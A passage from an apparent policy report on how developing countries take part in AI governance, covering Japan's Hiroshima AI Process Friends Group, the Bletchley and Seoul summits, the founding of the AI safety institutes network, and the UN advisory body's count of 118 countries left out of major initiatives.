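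Japan's diplomacy probably explains much of this pattern. The Japanese foreign ministry's *AI Diplomacy* lists an AI initiative with ASEAN from October 2025, another with Central Asia from December 2025, and a programme for training and AI governance in Africa. According to Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026), its minister discussed progress under a January 2026 memorandum with Japan while in Tokyo for the Friends Group meeting. A government with several such projects has good reason to support a voluntary process that Japan cares about, regardless of its opinion of the code.

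Supporting the process does not commit a country to the G7's side either. Serbia, a founding supporter, signed the agreement for a Chinese-backed AI cooperation organisation in July 2026, as did Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

### What supporters do

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls the Friends Group a "voluntary framework" whose participants meet online and in person to exchange information. Its first in-person meeting was in Tokyo on February 27 and 28, 2025. Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions attended, according to the *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025) from NICT, a Japanese state research institute. On the first day, they visited NICT and the technology company NEC. The ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*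 (2025) reports that on the second day, supporters presented their national AI policies and discussed risks, opportunities and what they expected from global governance.

Japan's stated aims for the meeting were more one-sided. Developing countries were to receive training to improve their understanding of AI policy and the Hiroshima process. *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists closer cooperation with countries outside the G7 and more reports from companies as aims, but does not mention collecting proposals for changes to the code.

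Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, chaired the meeting. In *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*, Iida (2025) lists two of his current positions as chair of the Friends Group and chair of the OECD's digital policy committee. Holding both positions could help supporters, since he can pass their concerns directly to the OECD, but they depend on a G7 official to do so.

The second meeting, in March 2026, was larger in most ways, but fewer governments attended. Only 34 of the 66 supporters came, including Japan, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Brazil attended as an observer, and 32 organisations from the Partners' Community took part. Developing countries sent more than their share of senior representatives. Five of the nine countries represented at ministerial level were Cambodia, Indonesia,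 Laos, Malaysia and Peru. The ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches, and an official from Singapore chaired one of the four discussion groups.

Japan helped some of these governments attend the meeting. Its foreign ministry invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam to Japan from March 14 to 20, a period that included the two-day meeting. The visit may explain Brazil's presence as an observer.

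The meeting ended with an action plan for the following year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes everything in it as voluntary. The plan names organisations to lead each activity:

- Japan, Thailand and the OECD lead workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework.
- Japan, Egypt and Singapore lead seminars on AI governance, together with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.
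- Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School study how the Hiroshima process fits with other sets of rules.
- Japan and the World Bank run an AI academy for supporting countries, covering skills, infrastructure and applications in local languages.

Japan is also listed as a leader of an effort to publish examples of how organisations use AI. The only other governments leading projects are Thailand, Egypt and Singapore, all in the G77. No other G7 government leads one, although Thailand plans to hold its workshop with Britain, Japan and the OECD. The plan's annex describes the Thai and Singaporean projects in some detail but has no entry for Egypt.

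Thailand's workshop is meant to test a prototype of an OECD toolkit that helps governments apply the AI principles, and to gather comments from Southeast Asia. Supporters can therefore influence the practical guidance. The plan's other activities mostly involve learning about existing rules, comparing them or sharing experience in applying them.

Companies and international organisations account for most of the annex. The UN Development Programme, for instance, plans to help more than 20 countries prepare for AI. Japan's aid agency wants to expand an online course for the Global South. These services could be useful, but countries receive them as beneficiaries, and many of the services would probably exist without the Friends Group.

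### Who revises the texts

None of the published documents gives supporters a formal role in changing the code or the reporting framework. CAIDP's timeline, which runs to spring 2026, lists no revision of the code. The question of supporters' role in changes has therefore arisen in practice only for the reporting framework, which the G7 and the OECD have handled through other channels.

The Friends Group already existed when the OECD tested the first questionnaire in the summer of 2024. By the time the G7 approved the final version that December, 55 countries and regions had joined it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes discussions with AI organisations during the drafting and agreement among the G7, but does not mention the supporters.

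Work on a revision was under way by November 2025. The OECD's staff presented four ideas to a GPAI plenary in Paris. Companies would choose some answers from fixed options, the framework would draw on the OECD's existing catalogue of AI tools, and the questions would differ for developers and users of AI, or for different industries. The fourth idea was to publicise the framework more widely, with presentations to the Friends Group. Japan's negotiator asked for attention to small businesses and for clearer presentation of the published reports.

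Only supporters that also belonged to GPAI, such as India and Singapore, could respond to these ideas at the plenary.

In December the G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD then announced a pilot of the new version at the Friends Group meeting in March 2026. Japan's account of the meeting describes an announcement, and the action plan includes no consultation on the draft, though supporters may have commented on it during the three hours of group discussion. Companies can try out the pilot by submitting reports, which gives a company such as Infosys a more direct way to influence the questions than most supporting governments have.

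### Guests at the summits

A developing country can also raise AI with the G7 leaders in person if the year's host invites it. *From Hiroshima to the World* (2024), by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Brazil, Comoros, the Cook Islands, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam among Japan's guests at Hiroshima in 2023. Four of them came as chairs of larger groups: Comoros for the African Union, the Cook Islands for the Pacific Islands Forum, India for the G20 and Indonesia for ASEAN.

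The leaders ordered the Hiroshima AI Process at the Hiroshima summit, but the talks that followed took place within the G7, so those regions did not take part in the drafting. India became a founding supporter a year after the summit, and Viet Nam and Indonesia joined as supporters in December 2024 and 2025. Brazil was still only an observer in March 2026.

Italy gave AI a larger place in its programme for guests. The guests at the Apulia summit in June 2024 included Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mauritania, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. They joined the G7 leaders for a session on AI, energy, Africa and the Mediterranean, at which Pope Francis spoke about AI. In their communiqué, the leaders then repeated their commitment to the reporting framework, which their ministers had agreed to three months earlier. The G7 governments had therefore chosen their next step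 on AI before they discussed it with the guests.

At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the session for Canada's guests, including Brazil, India and South Africa, was about energy security. The G7 leaders issued a separate statement on AI. One of its four themes was partnership with emerging and developing countries, which the leaders promised to pursue through several programmes, including the Friends Group. The guests' presence may have helped put development on the agenda. But the statement was the G7's own, and in it the leaders treat the Friends Group as a way of delivering help.

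The AI discussion at Évian in June 2026 was a working lunch for political leaders and the heads of technology companies. IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026) lists the seven G7 leaders, the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission, and executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, Cohere and the Indian company Sarvam AI, which was represented by its co-founder Pratyush Kumar. The article names no guest government. If its list is complete, the Indian government was absent from the G7's main conversation about AI, although an Indian company took part.

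Guests can persuade leaders, and a head of government who raises a problem over lunch may have more effect than an official's written comments. But guests cannot insist on a change, and they may not be there when the G7 returns to the subject. The supporters at least keep their status from one presidency to the next.

### Quick endorsement and slow use

Japan argues that open support spreads common rules beyond the countries that negotiated them. When Kishida launched the Friends Group, he asked its supporters to collaborate "as nations united by a common purpose" (Government of Japan, 2024). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now says that countries across the Global South are putting the guidelines and code into practice. The record supports Japan on the speed of endorsement. After four and a half years, Egypt was the only African adherent to the OECD's AI principles, while the Friends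 Group had four African supporters within two years. The group also reached most of Southeast Asia, where only Singapore had adhered to the OECD principles.

Countries have joined quickly partly because Japan asks little of them. A supporter does not have to pass a law, pay a fee or persuade its companies to report. The texts also require little of governments, because the code applies to developers of advanced AI, and few supporting countries had any in 2023. The lack of such developers is a fair reason for starting with the G7 and its companies, but a weaker one for leaving out countries whose people would use the systems. Those countries could have described harms that developers in California or Tokyo might miss, such as those caused by poor safety testing in African languages.

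In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer (2025), of the World Economic Forum, present the Hiroshima process as common ground among diverging national approaches. They also warn that governance models shaped outside the Global South could steer its technological development. Their favourable view of the process deserves some caution because the Forum belongs to the Partners' Community, but they are right that the two points are compatible. A shared code can save a small government the work of writing its own and still reflect the priorities of the countries that wrote it.

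Japan also has commercial reasons for promoting the process. Its foreign ministry connects this diplomacy with the expansion of Japanese AI businesses abroad. At the end of the March 2026 meeting, the parliamentary vice-minister, Tomoaki Shimada, called AI a pillar of Japan's growth strategy, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026). Shimada also promised to work with partners to create AI ecosystems suited to each country's circumstances. These aims can benefit both sides, but they make it harder to treat the number of supporters as a measure of agreement with the code.

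There is much less evidence that supporters use the rules than that they endorse them. One of the 25 organisations that have reported is a company from the G77. At least 20 G77 governments support the process, and three of them lead parts of the action plan. About half of all supporters attended the last meeting. The reporting figure is the weakest test of a government's commitment, because the entry rule excludes companies from some countries and other countries have few advanced developers. But even India, which has a large technology industry and is a member of GPAI, had produced only one report.

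CAIDP has a different objection, that voluntary commitments cannot give people clear legal protection. In June 2025 it welcomed the process but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. A supporting government can endorse the code, but endorsing it does not give the government power to make a foreign company comply. For that, the government would need its own law and enough staff to enforce it.

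The objection that Japan asks others to endorse finished work is therefore correct for the code, and mostly correct for the reporting framework. Governments were free to refuse, and some large ones have stayed away, but those that joined had to accept the code as the G7 wrote it. Japan has a stronger case about what could happen next. In 2026 Japan and ASEAN's digital ministers adopted a joint statement on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from the Hiroshima process. Singapore and Japan also plan to compare the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's expanded guide to AI governance, through a working group that Singapore chairs. Southeast Asian governments wrote the ASEAN guide, so the comparison could identify things they included that the G7 did not. The G7 would still have to decide whether to add any of them to its code.

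## From Bletchley Park to the network of institutes, 2023 and 2024

Two days after the G7 leaders published their code of conduct for AI developers, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, with a much broader guest list. Twenty-eight countries, 11 of them G77 members, and the European Union signed the summit's declaration in November 2023. Only nine countries and the EU founded the network of AI safety institutes a year later.

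### The signatories at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley summit was about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the harm they could cause in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The G77 signatories were Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China also signed. The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" and to bring more countries into their cooperation.

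South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the next summit in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak led an online session for heads of government, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. On the second day, ministers from a much larger group of countries met.

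The leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and the attached statement of intent that led to the Network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts. The EU took part at every stage. The following table compares the signatories with the countries that founded the Network.

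| Countries | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Seoul leaders, May 2024 | The Network, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | No |
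| Israel, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands, Spain | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the EU |
| Brazil, China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ireland | Yes | No | No | Only through the EU |
| Mexico | No | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand | Joined in October 2024 | Yes | No | No |

The next table gives the totals, leaving China out as before and treating Türkiye as European.

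| | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Seoul leaders | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| In the G77 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Global South by the income test | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The G77 share of countries fell only from 39% at Bletchley to 37% in the ministers' group at Seoul. In the Seoul leaders' group it was 10%, and Singapore was the only G77 country. By the income test, the leaders' group included no Global South countries. Most of the narrowing happened within the Seoul summit, because the hosts held two sessions with very different lists of countries and the smaller leaders' group agreed to create the Network.

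The wording also changed, from the "internationally inclusive" research network that governments had promised at Bletchley to the network "among key partners" that leaders wanted in Seoul. The Seoul leaders promised to include a wide range of participants in conversations about AI governance, but this is a much weaker commitment than offering them membership.

The ministers supported AI safety institutes in general. They planned to share good practice and test data through their institutes "or other relevant institutions", and they recognised that tests need to consider different cultures and languages. They also encouraged developing countries to take part in joint work. But they did not mention the Network in their statement, although the leaders had agreed to set it up the day before. The ministers from India, Nigeria and Indonesia endorsed the kind of work the Network would do, but their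 countries did not get a place in it.

Neither Seoul text explains why the list is smaller. Only four of the ten countries on it had institutes in May 2024: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Canada and South Korea had announced plans, and Australia, France, Germany and Italy had none, so already having an institute cannot have been the reason. The smaller group probably began to form at Bletchley, since the Seoul leaders referred to the outcome of an earlier leaders' session there on safety testing.

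### How Kenya became a founder

In September 2024, the US Departments of Commerce and State named the network's founding members. The list included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, which IAPS noted would take part only through the EU. France had its own seat alongside the EU's, and no explanation for the difference is on record.

There is no stated reason for choosing Kenya either. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners" but did not explain how any country had qualified.

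Kenya's relations with the United States are the most likely explanation. Earlier in 2024 Raimondo met Kenya's digital minister, Eliud Owalo, and they agreed to look for ways to cooperate on AI, "including potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* also covers data flows between the two countries and American investment in Kenyan data centres. On May 23, the day after the Seoul summit ended, the two countries' presidents announced a strategic dialogue on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. DW's *Biden says Kenya in line to be 1st sub-Saharan non-NATO ally* reports that President Biden said during the Kenyan president's visit that he would make Kenya a major non-NATO ally, the first in sub-Saharan Africa.

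Kenya's membership also helped the founders, because a group of only rich countries would have found it awkward to promise to share the benefits of AI with the whole world. But Nigeria or Rwanda could have filled that role too, because both had signed the same two texts as Kenya, at Bletchley and in Seoul.

Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, gives Kenya more of the credit. *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* (Opoku, 2026) traces the country's place in the Network to a deliberate strategy. In March 2024 President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology, the first such post in Africa. Thigo already sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, one of six Africans among its 39 members. That same month, Kenya was also an original co-sponsor of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

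This diplomacy probably made Kenya an easy choice, but Opoku does not show that it led to the invitation. Opoku also advises other African governments to pursue membership rather than wait to be asked, which is hard to do because the Network has no published way to apply. Opoku argues that international influence is hollow without a domestic foundation, but Kenya helped found the Network four months before launching its national AI strategy in March 2025.

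Kenya had no AI safety institute when it joined. Shortly before the first meeting, CSIS wrote that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would create one. The September announcement referred to experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". Kenya's nearest equivalent was Thigo's office, a diplomatic post that belongs to the presidency and the foreign affairs department, so the network either interpreted "scientific office" loosely or did not require one.

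### The San Francisco meeting

The US AI Safety Institute chaired the Network from its first meeting, in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. Technical staff from the member governments discussed AI-generated content, testing and risk assessment with companies, academics and civil society groups. Scientists from governments outside the Network also took part, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, but those governments were not parties to the mission statement, which the ten members had agreed before the meeting began.

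In the mission statement, the members set out four areas of work:

- Research: they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with other scientists and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: they plan to develop common practices for testing advanced systems, possibly through joint exercises.
- Guidance: they plan to agree on matters such as how to interpret test results.
- Inclusion: they plan to engage countries and other partners "in all regions of the world" by sharing information and technical tools.

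The fourth area is the only one mainly about non-members. The founders hope it will help more people take part in the science of AI safety. The promise has no budget, deadline or minimum amount of sharing, and it gives non-members no right to attend meetings or propose tests. A government in Ghana or Peru could get a useful testing tool from the Network but would have no say in what the tool measured.

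Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and related work, including $3.8 million from USAID, the US aid agency. USAID planned to spend its share on research, training and the safe use of AI in the developing countries it worked with. Australia and South Korea committed money to their own national research programmes. Most of the help for countries outside the Network therefore came from one member's aid budget rather than a joint fund.

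The Network also presented the results of its first joint test. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work, which used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts instead of relying on a text it had been given. NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results. If so, a test that works well in English may not be reliable when translated for use elsewhere.

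Singapore helped lead the test, which shows that a small G77 country can influence the technical work if it has a working institute. Kenya was a member but did not lead the test. KBC and other Kenyan state media mostly reported what membership would allow the country to do. Mabonga reports in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* that Thigo said the Network would share knowledge and help avoid fragmented rules, and told the meeting that the benefits of AI innovation should reach every country.

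The founders left important questions about the network open, including how it would make decisions. CSIS described it at the time as having no hierarchy, with members acting by consensus or choosing which projects to join. CSIS wanted countries that contributed more money, staff and expertise to have more say, and expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge. Such a rule would have rewarded real work, but Kenya's vote would have counted for less than Britain's from the start.

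### The case for a small group

CSIS and IAPS both published advice on membership before the San Francisco meeting. They agreed that the Network should grow and expected developing countries to notice risks that the founders had missed. They differed from advocates of wide membership mainly in proposing conditions on who could join and what rights they would have.

CSIS was most concerned about capacity. It suggested that countries should show a minimum level of expertise before joining, since members without it would make cooperation harder and add little. The standard could be expensive to meet. The more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each, most of them technical specialists, and typical budgets of around $10 million a year, though the British institute had about $65 million. Countries that could not meet the standard might work with the Network through the OECD, GPAI or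 the G20.

IAPS paid more attention to secrecy. Some tests check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and their results can be sensitive for national security. Details of how a model works could also help others build dangerous systems. Companies might stop giving institutes voluntary access to their models if they knew the results would go to many governments, some with weak cybersecurity.

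IAPS therefore proposed three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries just starting work on AI safety would be associate members, able to join working groups and observe decisions. Other countries, companies and researchers could be observers and contribute to particular projects. IAPS also suggested joint funding so that poorer members could take part.

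This would allow many more countries to join, but it would also lower the status of some founders. Kenya had no institute in November 2024, so under the IAPS definitions it would probably have been an associate member without a vote. A strict version of the CSIS test could have excluded it altogether. The founders almost certainly did not apply either standard to themselves, and it would be unfair to apply one only to countries that ask to join later.

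The secrecy argument is also weaker than it first appears, because IAPS advised against sharing the most sensitive material through the Network. It recommended that companies keep giving individual institutes early access to their models, and that only governments with existing intelligence ties share methods for some national security tests. If members follow that advice, admitting Rwanda or Chile to the Network would not give them access to the most sensitive material.

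Much of the remaining material is safe to share. IAPS's examples include testing software, definitions of AI incidents and lessons from setting up an institute. These are especially useful to a government starting from nothing.

Capacity and speed are better reasons for caution. A technical group gets little done if most of its members can only listen, and 40 governments take longer than ten to agree on a text. But three institutes led the first joint test without waiting until every member could contribute equally. Small working groups inside a larger Network could keep much of that speed, as IAPS recognised.

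### The case for a wider group

The strongest reason for a wider membership is that many harms depend on where people use a system. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher who helps draft her country's AI policy, calls these "deployment risks". She contrasts them with "model risks", such as deception or help with biological weapons, which institutes can study in a laboratory. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers and a welfare system that offers no way to appeal.

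Orembo also describes translation systems that have mistranslated the word for antibiotics as the word for insecticides. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still make that mistake in a language nobody tested. Researchers in the affected country are most likely to know which words and uses to check.

Some of these problems lie outside the Network's work. CSIS uses "AI safety" to mean the risks of advanced systems, which excludes simple credit-scoring programs. A body that tried to deal with every harmful use of software would have little time left for dangerous new models. Translation errors do fall within the Network's work, because people use advanced general-purpose models to translate, and the first joint test covered several languages. Widening the membership could therefore improve the Network's existing work without changing its purpose.

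Orembo considers Kenya's seat an encouraging first step, but writes that the country still lacks the technical capacity to test imported advanced systems or contribute its own benchmarks. She argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce evidence, not just seats at meetings. Her argument partly supports the CSIS position, since she accepts that capacity matters. But CSIS would admit a country only after it develops expertise, and joint projects inside the Network could be one way to develop it.

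Countries that join the Network late could also face the disadvantage that GPAI's applicants had with the OECD principles. CSIS expected the Network to help shape safety practices around the world, and thought the European Commission's AI Office might use the Network's work when writing rules for developers. The members had already agreed at San Francisco that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and involve many kinds of participants. A later member could easily accept those principles, but it would be harder to change which risks the institutes measured, and in which languages, once they had built tests and collected years of results.

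Regional institutes might satisfy both sides. In *Safer together* (2024), The Future Society, a policy research group, pointed to the EU's seat as a model for countries that want representation without each building an institute. It also urged the Network to work with the African Union and ASEAN. Orembo wants an African Union institute that pools scarce experts, and IAPS thought regional bodies could avoid wasteful duplication.

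The EU example is less encouraging on independence, since Germany and Italy did not get the separate seats they might have expected. The EU also has a large AI Office and shared legislation, which the African Union lacks. Still, a regional institute could probably hire more specialists than most of its member countries could alone. It would also have a mandate to speak for the region, which Kenya has never had in the Network.

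### India, with or without an institute

India is a useful test of both arguments. Its large technology industry and many AI specialists would have helped it meet a capacity requirement more easily than Kenya, and its huge number of users and languages makes it a good place to find problems that tests in English miss. India signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, but it was not a founding member of the network.

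There is no public explanation for India's absence from the network. India had no AI safety institute in 2024, but neither did Kenya, which was a member. There is also no evidence that India asked to join and was refused. The clearest record of Indian thinking from that time comes from policy researchers, and it suggests that the country had not decided what it wanted.

In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for a national AI safety institute in India. It said an institute could give the government technical expertise, reduce the need for burdensome regulation, and help Indian companies sell abroad by making their safety practices compatible with those of other countries.

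A month later, Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, described two camps in the Indian debate. One thought that an Indian institute would encourage other developing countries to follow and would stop richer countries from dominating global norms. The other feared a new layer of bureaucracy and wondered whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, also reported that officials in the GPAI negotiations considered access to computing power at least as important as safety.

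Chaudhuri proposed something quite different from the British or American institutes. It would be based at a leading technology university or an innovation hub, with links to researchers around the country, and would not need to be called an institute. People from countries such as Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans on AI for farming, water and health. They would have access to cheap computing power and could adapt open models with data from India and similar countries. The government would leave regulation to its existing ministries.

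The proposal gives serious attention to the needs of developing countries, but it does not deal fully with safety testing. A laboratory that builds farming tools can learn a lot about how AI fails in practice, but it would also need specialists in safety testing and access to a new American model to tell the government whether that model would help someone attack the power grid. India would need both kinds of work to take a full part in the Network.

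In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024), of the New Delhi research group The Dialogue, proposed a version closer to the existing institutes. A central body would coordinate universities, companies and civil society groups. It would help set standards, advise the government and check how sectors such as health and finance used AI. She expected it to be a bridge between rich and poor countries and the first AI safety institute in the Global South, although by the G77 test Singapore had already opened the first.

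The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, two months after the Network's launch. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement much like Sahiba's, in which universities and companies take on projects. The institute was to base its research on Indian data and the country's social and linguistic diversity. The government had already selected eight projects on responsible AI and invited proposals for more, on subjects including deepfake detection, AI content labelling and tools for stress-testing AI systems.

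India's plans overlapped a good deal with the Network's. The founders had made AI-generated content and testing two of the three main subjects of their first meeting. India's work on its own languages could have filled an obvious gap in the founders' work, and the Network's methods could have saved Indian researchers some effort. But creating an institute did not make India a member, because the founders had set no rule that having one qualified a country to join.

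It is also unclear how far the institute has developed. In October 2026, twenty months after the announcement, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for India to have one. It describes such institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop ways to measure it, which is narrower than a programme of university projects. It warns that other countries will define AI safety for the developing world if India waits.

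The government has put more emphasis on the UN. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports a July 2026 speech in which Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that global talks on AI governance must take place there, and that developing countries had to close their capacity gaps before they could participate meaningfully. A UN forum gives India the support of many other developing countries, which it would not have in a group of ten. But it is a poor substitute for joint technical tests, and India could reasonably want both.

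### China as a rival

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul statements. When the United States named the Network's members, Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence". IAPS explained the absence by pointing to American concerns that China might misuse AI. Lack of capacity cannot be the reason, because China develops some of the world's most advanced AI.

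Britain had already been cautious about China at Bletchley. IAPS noted that Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the summit's meetings. By the San Francisco meeting, the United States was presenting AI testing as a matter of national security. Alongside the Network's launch, it announced a task force of American agencies to test models for military, cyber and weapons risks, partly to keep adversaries from misusing American technology.

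The argument about secrecy is much stronger for China than for Nigeria or India. A rival could learn how to get more out of its own models even from a discussion of testing methods that seems harmless. But leaving China out also does more harm, because the Network cannot establish worldwide safety practices without one of the main countries that build advanced AI.

IAPS suggested two compromises. China could become an associate member and join only projects that would benefit both sides. Or the Network could exclude the Chinese government but invite Chinese researchers as observers, for example from Tsinghua University or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has produced widely used testing tools. Raimondo had hinted before the San Francisco meeting that Chinese scientists might attend. Either arrangement would have allowed some technical cooperation without giving Beijing a vote.

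## The United Nations count of who was left out, 2024

In September 2024, two months before the network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco, a United Nations (UN) advisory group reported that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of the seven international AI initiatives it compared, while the G7 members were party to all seven. The count of 118 became the most quoted figure on representation in AI governance.

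Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They met in New York, Geneva and Singapore and consulted more than 2,000 people. Their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflected a majority consensus, so members did not have to agree with every point in it.

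### How the Advisory Body counted

The sample consisted of seven initiatives from outside the UN that involved more than one region:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- the declaration by GPAI's ministers (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
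- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Several countries from other regions, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay, joined its negotiations on AI.

In international law, a "party" is usually a state that has accepted a treaty. The Advisory Body used the word more loosely, for any country that had endorsed the text. For the Council of Europe, it counted the countries that took part in the drafting.

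Countries got no credit for initiatives they had joined only through the European Union or the African Union. For example, the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration but Austria did not, so Austria got no credit for it. This rule lowers the scores of many EU countries but does not change the count of 118, because every EU country took part in the Council of Europe group.

The rule matters much more for Africa. The African Union joined the G20 in September 2023, and counting its seat would have removed every African country from the 118, leaving 70. The Advisory Body was right not to count the seat, since the G20 had adopted its principles four years before the African Union joined.

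| Initiatives | Countries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Six | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| Five | 5 | Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain |
| Four | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Three | 10 | Chile, Indonesia, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and six EU countries |
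| Two | 23 | Including China, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and Rwanda |
| One | 21 | Including Colombia, Egypt, Russia, Senegal and South Africa |
| None | 118 | Almost all in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean |

The numbers add up to 193, so the distribution covers every UN member state. The Advisory Body's chart names only the seven countries in the top row. The other names come from comparing the membership lists of the seven initiatives. The results match the chart's count in every row and its regional totals, so they very probably identify the same countries.

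No G77 country was party to more than four initiatives. Argentina, Brazil, India and Singapore came highest.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The "others" in the first group include the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The one East European country is Belarus. The six African countries that were party to at least one of the seven are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. No Caribbean country was party to any, and Costa Rica was the only Central American country that was.

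The Advisory Body's slides on its findings, *Governing AI for Humanity*, add that nine of the 118 countries left out were among the "top-60 AI nations". The slides identify neither the nine countries nor the ranking. If all sixty are UN member states, 51 of them (85%) were party to at least one initiative, compared with 24 of the other 133 (18%). Countries with more AI activity were therefore much more likely to be included. The forums may have looked for expertise, or they may have looked for wealthy partners, who tend to have more expertise.

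### How the choice of initiatives affects the result

Only seven countries were party to all seven texts in the sample, and the number could not have been higher because one text is a statement issued only by the G7's ministers. Without that statement, Australia and Türkiye would also have been party to every text, and the number would be nine. The number of countries party to none would still be 118, because every G7 country was also party to other texts.

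The seven initiatives overlap a great deal. Of the 75 countries that were party to at least one, 46 adhered to the OECD principles. The G20 principles add six countries to those 46, the Council of Europe group adds 17, and GPAI adds only Senegal. The Bletchley Declaration adds five: Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. The G7 and Seoul statements add none.

Several of these initiatives also built on earlier ones. The G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, and 25 of the 27 countries in the Seoul ministers' group had already signed the Bletchley Declaration. Belonging to one forum often made it easier for a country to join the next. The gap between a score of seven and a score of two therefore partly reflects the same connections counted several times.

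Of the seven initiatives, the Council of Europe group affects the count of 118 countries the most. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, such as those of the African Union and ASEAN, but included this one, presumably because countries from other regions took part. Sixteen countries were party to this group and to none of the other six initiatives. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including Andorra, Monaco and San Marino, and the other is Uruguay.

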